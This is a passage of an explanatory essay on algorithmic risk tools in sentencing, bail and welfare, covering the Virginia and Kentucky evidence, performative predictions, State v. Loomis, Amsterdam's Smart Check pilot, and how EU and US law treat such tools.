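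The tool did not detectably change racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

A separate tool for sex offenders had the unintended effect of shortening sentences on average, even though its scores could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, much as Albright later suggested about bail. In interviews, judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

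In some courts, a judge who departs from the score is usually making a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. When these judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. Narayanan notes that the other 10 per cent outperformed it, apparently by using information it lacked. Sentencing is different because judges may properly consider more than risk. A Virginia judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that he is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment.

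### When a score helps to make itself true

If risk scores affect sentences, they may also affect the behaviour they predict. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call a tool performative when its prediction influences the outcome. They imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. A tool rates him as high risk, so the judge gives him five years in prison instead of probation. A cellmate extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man who owes the gang money. The prediction has come true, but Terrell would not have killed anyone if the judge had given him probation.

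This can happen only if scores influence sentences and imprisonment makes people more likely to offend. There is good evidence from Virginia and Kentucky that scores influence judges. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite many studies of the effects of imprisonment, which can cause people to lose their jobs, homes and family ties. Many of these studies compare imprisoned people with similar people who received other sentences. These comparisons can mislead if judges imprison people who seem more dangerous in ways the records don't show.

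Stevenson and Doleac avoided much of this problem by comparing people near the cutoff. They found that the net effect of imprisonment in Virginia was to *reduce* reoffending over the seven years after sentencing, though that figure includes time in prison, when people have less opportunity to offend. Prison may still have made some of them worse, as in Terrell's case. Pretrial detention may have different effects. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, cite research finding that high bail, which often leads to detention, increased reoffending in the long run.

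### Accurate about which future?

Performativity makes "accurate" ambiguous. Suppose 100 men have records like the burglar's. The police will arrest 30 of them within two years if the court puts them on probation, and 50 within two years of release if it sends them to prison. The court imprisons anyone with a score above 0.4.

| Score given to all 100 | Sentence | Later rearrests |
|---|---|---|
| **0.30** | Probation | 30 |
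| **0.50** | Prison | 50 |

Both scores turn out to be perfectly calibrated, so a developer who checked either one against the records would find nothing wrong. But using 0.50 leads to 20 more rearrests. The 0.50 score accurately predicts what happens to these men during and after prison, but not what they would have done on probation.

Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem. If prison raised the number of rearrests to 80, a score of 0.80 would have a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.21 for a score of 0.30. The tool that did more harm would rate better because it made the men's behaviour more predictable. The earlier argument for honest probabilities took the true probability as given, but here it depends on the reported score.

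Detention before trial can make a correct prediction that a defendant will commit a crime look wrong. A man who would have committed a robbery if released can't commit it while he is in jail.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose that tools give a separate prediction for each possible sentence. In the example, the court would see a risk of 0.30 for probation and 0.50 for prison, and could consider the difference. They know of no tool that does this. COMPAS's developers drew heavily on a British reconviction scale whose creators said it ignored any effect of the sentence.

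Separate predictions also help to distinguish the causes of crime from the effects of past decisions. In another example from Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, judges have tended to imprison people with blue hair, and prison makes people offend. Blue hair then predicts reoffending even though it doesn't directly cause it. They suggest comparing people who received the same sentence, which should make the link disappear. They call this method crude, and it can mislead. If judges imprison people who are either dangerous or blue-haired, the blue-haired prisoners will be less dangerous on average than the others, and blue hair will appear to protect against reoffending. To avoid this error, a developer needs either a sound account of how judges chose their sentences or an experiment.

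### Looking for causes

Barabas and colleagues want courts to stop using machine learning to predict individual crimes and instead use data to find out what causes crime and which interventions reduce it. The first American assessments, in the 1920s, were meant to help choose treatment, whereas the statistical tools of the 1970s relied on fixed facts such as age and criminal history. Later tools added things a programme might change, such as drug use and employment, but developers still chose most of them by how well they predicted reoffending.

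A good predictor may be a poor target for treatment. For example, heavy policing can produce both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict arrests, but a course that made people less resentful wouldn't reduce arrests if policing stayed the same.

The people at highest risk may also not be the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose job training would lower one man's chance of rearrest from 0.60 to 0.58, and another's from 0.40 to 0.20. If there is only one place, a ranking by risk would give it to the first man, but giving it to the second would reduce the chance of rearrest by ten times as much. Estimating such effects requires evidence about what happens with and without the training, ideally from an experiment that assigns people to it at random. Barabas and colleagues report that only 16 per cent of the interventions in a large American survey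 had been through a randomised evaluation. They would use machine learning only to suggest causes to test.

This is a better use of data when a court is choosing among services, but it doesn't remove the need for prediction. A judge deciding on bail can't wait for a trial of every intervention and still has to estimate what the defendant will do if released. It also doesn't remove the need for value judgements. One experiment in Philadelphia compared light and stricter supervision of low-risk offenders. Officers who watch people more closely may detect more of their offences, so someone has to decide whether recorded arrests are a fair measure of success. Judging success by employment or family stability might favour a different programme.

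### Can an algorithm be fair?

Narayanan thinks much of the fairness debate rests on a category error, because it assigns fairness to the wrong kind of thing. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including its officials, rules and appeal procedures. He calls such a system an "algorithmic bureaucracy" when software does part of the work.

He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to detaining someone for a crime he hasn't committed, or to using a score that he can't understand or challenge. Similarly, Dutch authorities in the 2010s used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and without a chance to appeal. The scandal brought down the government. Spreading the false accusations evenly across groups would not have helped the people who couldn't contest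 them.

Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators discover how much they value one thing against another by comparing particular policies, rather than simply carrying out aims settled in advance. They may not be able to say in general how much public safety they would give up for more liberty, but they can say which of two bail policies they prefer. A learning algorithm needs an explicit objective before it starts. If officials can't supply one, engineers may choose whatever objective is convenient. Narayanan recommends letting officials revise the objective after they see the policies it produces.

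The phrase "category error" overstates Narayanan's case. A category error would have no exceptions, but he accepts that a discriminatory algorithm adequately explains the problem in a few cases, such as a tool for screening job applicants that Amazon abandoned because of gender bias. He also thinks that unequal error rates can alert people to discrimination in the wider system. His examples do establish that no statistic about a tool is enough to show that an institution treats people fairly. In Kentucky, for example, one tool had different effects in different counties.

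Tools can still be compared, and an agency often has to choose between two that the same officials would use under the same rules. If one makes fewer mistakes about everyone, the agency has a good reason to prefer it, even if the appeals procedure also needs reform. An agency can also compare a tool with unaided judges. Narayanan cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic bail decisions reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing detention, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But the algorithm made the decisions in that simulation, whereas judges can ignore a tool, and Virginia saw no such gains.

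Comparing risk tools also leaves open how much detention is justified. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan discusses, asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. Other surveys might give different answers, but an agency that only asked which tool was better would never consider whether any tool was good enough to justify detention.

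Abandoning tools would not remove bias or self-fulfilling predictions. A judge who privately expects a man to reoffend may give him a sentence that makes it more likely, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out that such expectations are hard to examine. Pruss describes an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which American federal judges decided fictitious cases. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant predicted their decisions better than the precedents did, although the judges gave only legal reasons in writing. An auditor with access to a tool can change one input and run it again, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the case. The auditor would still need the court's records to learn what judges did with the score. In Virginia, researchers could estimate the tool's effect because they had sentencing records from before it was introduced and a comparison group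 of defendants to whom it didn't apply.

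## Who should make the value judgements in a risk tool?

Different people probably decided that the risk tool in the burglar's case should predict rearrest, picked the records it learned from, and set its threshold at 0.4. The parole board may never have met any of them. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because their designers have to make trade-offs, some of which affect one group more than another.

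The table lists the main choices for two public systems, from the first idea to the final decision. The systems are COMPAS as Wisconsin uses it and Smart Check, which Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for investigation.

| Choice | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Smart Check in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether to use a tool** | State corrections department, then individual judges | City welfare officials |
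| **Target outcome** | Northpointe: a new arrest within two years | City officials: an application worth investigating |
| **Inputs and weights** | Northpointe, which keeps the weights secret | City data scientists, who disclosed the model |
| **Fairness criterion** | Northpointe, which defends predictive parity | City officials |
| **Threshold** | Northpointe, which set the score levels | City officials: 0.56 |
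| **What to do about a score** | The judge | Enforcement staff, then another official |

A private company made most of these choices in Wisconsin, and civil servants made them in Amsterdam. Elected representatives made hardly any of them in either place.

### A sentence in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report in his file rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

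The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out Loomis's three arguments that the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments by seven votes to none, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports.

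On secrecy, the court said that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers, including the one that listed 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The same opportunities would protect the burglar from a clerk's mistake, but they wouldn't help him argue that the tool counts his youth too heavily or that its developer chose the wrong outcome to predict.

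The court held that including a defendant's sex makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. But a man whose score rises because he is a man gets no obvious benefit. The court could have said that accuracy matters more than his complaint, a value judgement that others could dispute. Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, so the court did not decide that question.

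The court also restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports to judges must include warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, that nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that its developer did not design it for sentencing.

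It is hard to see how a judge can follow all of this, because the same opinion allows judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison. If two burglars would both otherwise go to prison and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the score has helped determine who goes to prison.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that the warnings don't tell judges how strong the criticisms are. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about race can't work out whether to discount a Black defendant's score, or by how much.

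Loomis's case was also easy in one respect. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so the court did not have to decide what should happen when a score changes the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Amsterdam chooses a definition

Amsterdam tried to avoid both the secrecy of COMPAS and the scandals that other Dutch welfare algorithms had caused. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 items, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Officials hoped it would send fewer people for investigation and find more faulty applications among them. An investigation can involve demands for bank records and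 unannounced home visits, so a wrong flag harms applicants even if they eventually get the money.

The city then had to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
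| **Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Flags that were wrong** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Officials chose the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The model was about 30 per cent worse for non-Dutch applicants by this measure and 70 per cent worse by the false positive rate, in the third row. It was worse for Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row.

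The city's measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of people needing no investigation who are wrongly flagged. Two groups can be equal on the city's measure and still have very different false positive rates. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others needed no investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each whole group, the false positive rates would have been about 26 and 35 per cent. An applicant who needed no investigation would still have been about a third more likely to face one if they weren't Dutch. Officials could defend this as an equal burden on each community, but that applicant might well prefer equal false positive rates. The figures also depend on past investigators' labels, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

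To correct the model, the data scientists gave more weight in training to faulty applications from people with Western nationalities and less to faulty ones from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for sound applications. This weakened the link between nationality and faults in the data. In tests, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

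Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This claim is stronger than the impossibility theorem, because a bad tool can still improve on several fairness criteria at once.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, since more than half of the training records were of applications worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applications. A higher threshold would have reduced flags, but nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction.

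The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Some of the team wanted another year of testing. Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Four claims to authority

Developers have a practical claim to make these value judgements, because they know the options. They make hundreds of small choices about how to match records and handle missing data, and no parliament could vote on each one. But skill in estimating probabilities doesn't give anyone special insight into how bad a needless month in jail is. Berk and colleagues, who are themselves statisticians and computer scientists, say that stakeholders should settle the trade-offs through law and politics.

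A judge or parole board knows more about the particular case, has to give reasons, and may have to defend them on appeal. But if every board sets its own threshold, whether the burglar is released depends on which board hears his case. An agency can set one threshold for everybody and check the results. Amsterdam's officials did this conscientiously, and even tested their caseworkers for bias. They also expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year, which is a reason not to let them alone decide how much harm a wrongful investigation does.

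Legislatures already weigh one person's liberty against another's safety when they set maximum sentences, and they could do the same for risk tools. If a statute specified that wrongly detaining someone is at least twice as bad as wrongly releasing someone, no court could use a threshold below about 0.67. Few laws are so specific. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cites a Kentucky statute that requires judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing. It also cites an Ohio statute that requires the corrections department to choose a single "validated" tool, but validation measures how well a tool predicts and doesn't determine how to weigh its errors.

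The US Congress came closer to choosing a fairness criterion in the First Step Act of 2018, which created a risk assessment system for federal prisoners. Every year, the attorney general must check whether reoffending rates differ between demographic groups among prisoners with the same classification, and reduce unwarranted differences as far as possible. The provision contains nothing about false positive rates. Its requirement resembles calibration, so Congress in effect sided with COMPAS's defenders, though its members may not have seen it that way.

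A legislature may also neglect people if the majority has no reason to fear ending up in their position, which is the best argument for giving authority to the people a tool assesses. From late 2021, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council's objections led the city to drop some items, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the whole project, arguing that an experiment on everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city also wanted to find honest mistakes, so the disagreement was partly about what the tool should detect.

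The city went ahead anyway. Giving the committee a veto would also have been a problem, because taxpayers and applicants whom caseworkers wrongly flag have an interest in welfare spending too. The conflict is sharper in criminal justice, where false positives harm defendants and false negatives harm future victims, whom nobody can identify in order to consult.

These claims conflict less if they apply to different choices. A legislature should decide a tool's purpose, the outcome it predicts and the acceptable range of weights for each kind of error, after hearing from the people the tool will assess. An agency can then choose and test a tool within those limits, and developers can make the remaining choices if they report which ones change many people's scores. Amsterdam did much of this in the wrong order. City councillors learned of Smart Check the month its pilot was due to start, and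 one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### What the public thinks is fair

One could also ask the public to choose a fairness criterion. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried this in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. They had people compare algorithms and worked out which definition best matched each person's choices. Demographic parity was most often the best match for predicting crime and skin cancer, even when the researchers explained the alternatives.

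This is awkward for specialists, most of whom think demographic parity is a poor standard for predicting risk. Perhaps people care more about who gets locked up than about who gets misclassified. But their answers also depend on what they are asked. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, asked 502 online workers to choose between pairs of bail models. The participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and a sizeable minority strongly favoured the other side of every trade-off. A legislature can use such results to learn which policies people will resent, but not to find a criterion that everybody accepts.

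In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2020) start from disagreement and look for a tool that the opposing sides could accept, rather than one that is perfectly fair or accurate. They train the model only on white offenders and then use it for everyone, so that it treats Black offenders as if they were white, with further adjustments where necessary. They aim to answer the most visible complaints about racial bias, whether or not those complaints are correct.

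A compromise of this kind has advantages in a legislature that would otherwise agree on nothing. But if the same record predicts different behaviour in the two groups, the tool will misjudge Black offenders. A tool can also be politically acceptable only because the people it harms have no political influence, so acceptance is not enough to justify it.

### Is disclosure enough?

If people can't agree on who should decide, they could at least ask that whoever decides do so openly. A developer could disclose the uncertainty behind each choice, the values that motivated it, or its likely effects on things people care about, though disclosing one of these may not reveal the others.

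Disclosing the uncertainty leaves the most for others to decide, but there are too many choices to report in full, and few judges could use all the detail. Disclosing motives works well when the effects of a choice are easy to see. If a developer says that she used arrests because convictions take too long, a critic can see what she gave up and argue for the alternative. Her motives are less helpful when the effects surprise even her. One model for diagnosing skin cancer learned that photographs of malignant growths were more likely to include a ruler. Its designers could have described their aims honestly without revealing this.

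Smart Check had the same problem. Officials were open about wanting equal false positive shares and had defensible reasons for choosing that measure, but only the pilot results revealed that the model was biased against women and Dutch applicants. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on Smart Check, shows how disclosed information can go out of date. It marks the tool as out of use but still lists among its advantages that it treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do, though the pilot supported neither claim.

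Disclosure was still valuable, because the city's release of the model and the tests it ran for journalists let outsiders discover the bias against parents that officials had missed. Loomis had no such opportunity. But as the Participation Council found, knowing about a choice doesn't give anybody the power to change it.

### What the law settles

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Other tools that law enforcement authorities use to predict offending or reoffending are classed as high-risk under the Act, as are tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for welfare.

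Whether the ban covers a tool therefore depends largely on the word "solely". The burglar's score is an automated profile, but it draws on his criminal record, and a parole board also considers other evidence. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much human review and facts like a criminal record must contribute to keep a tool outside the ban.

The Act's requirements for high-risk tools include checking the data for bias, testing accuracy and providing for human oversight, but they don't specify a fairness criterion or how bad a false positive is. A city that built another Smart Check could probably choose any of the four measures in the table. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants Dutch public bodies to stop using them without waiting for one (Van Trigt, 2026).

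American law offers little to a defendant whose only complaint is that a tool makes more mistakes about people of his race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect doesn't violate the Constitution unless there is a discriminatory purpose. Some statutes go further and prohibit unjustified disparate impact, which is an unequal effect regardless of intent. Federal law lets workers challenge a hiring test on this ground, for example, but that law doesn't apply to sentencing. The Justice Department also used to forbid unjustified disparate impact by bodies that receive its funds, which include many police forces and courts. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the department removed the prohibition from its rules.

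If an agency sets a different threshold for each race to equalise error rates, a court may treat that as intentional discrimination. Federal law therefore makes a single threshold easier to defend than separate ones, even when it produces unequal error rates.

State laws differ. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to challenge racial disparities in sentencing without proving that anyone intended them. A 2019 Idaho law addresses the secrecy that Loomis complained of. It requires developers of pretrial tools to open their data and records to public inspection, lets defendants see how the tool calculated their own scores, and bars anyone from invoking trade secrets to prevent this. A defendant in Idaho can therefore find out how much a pretrial tool counted his age against him, but the law still lets the developer decide how much age should count.
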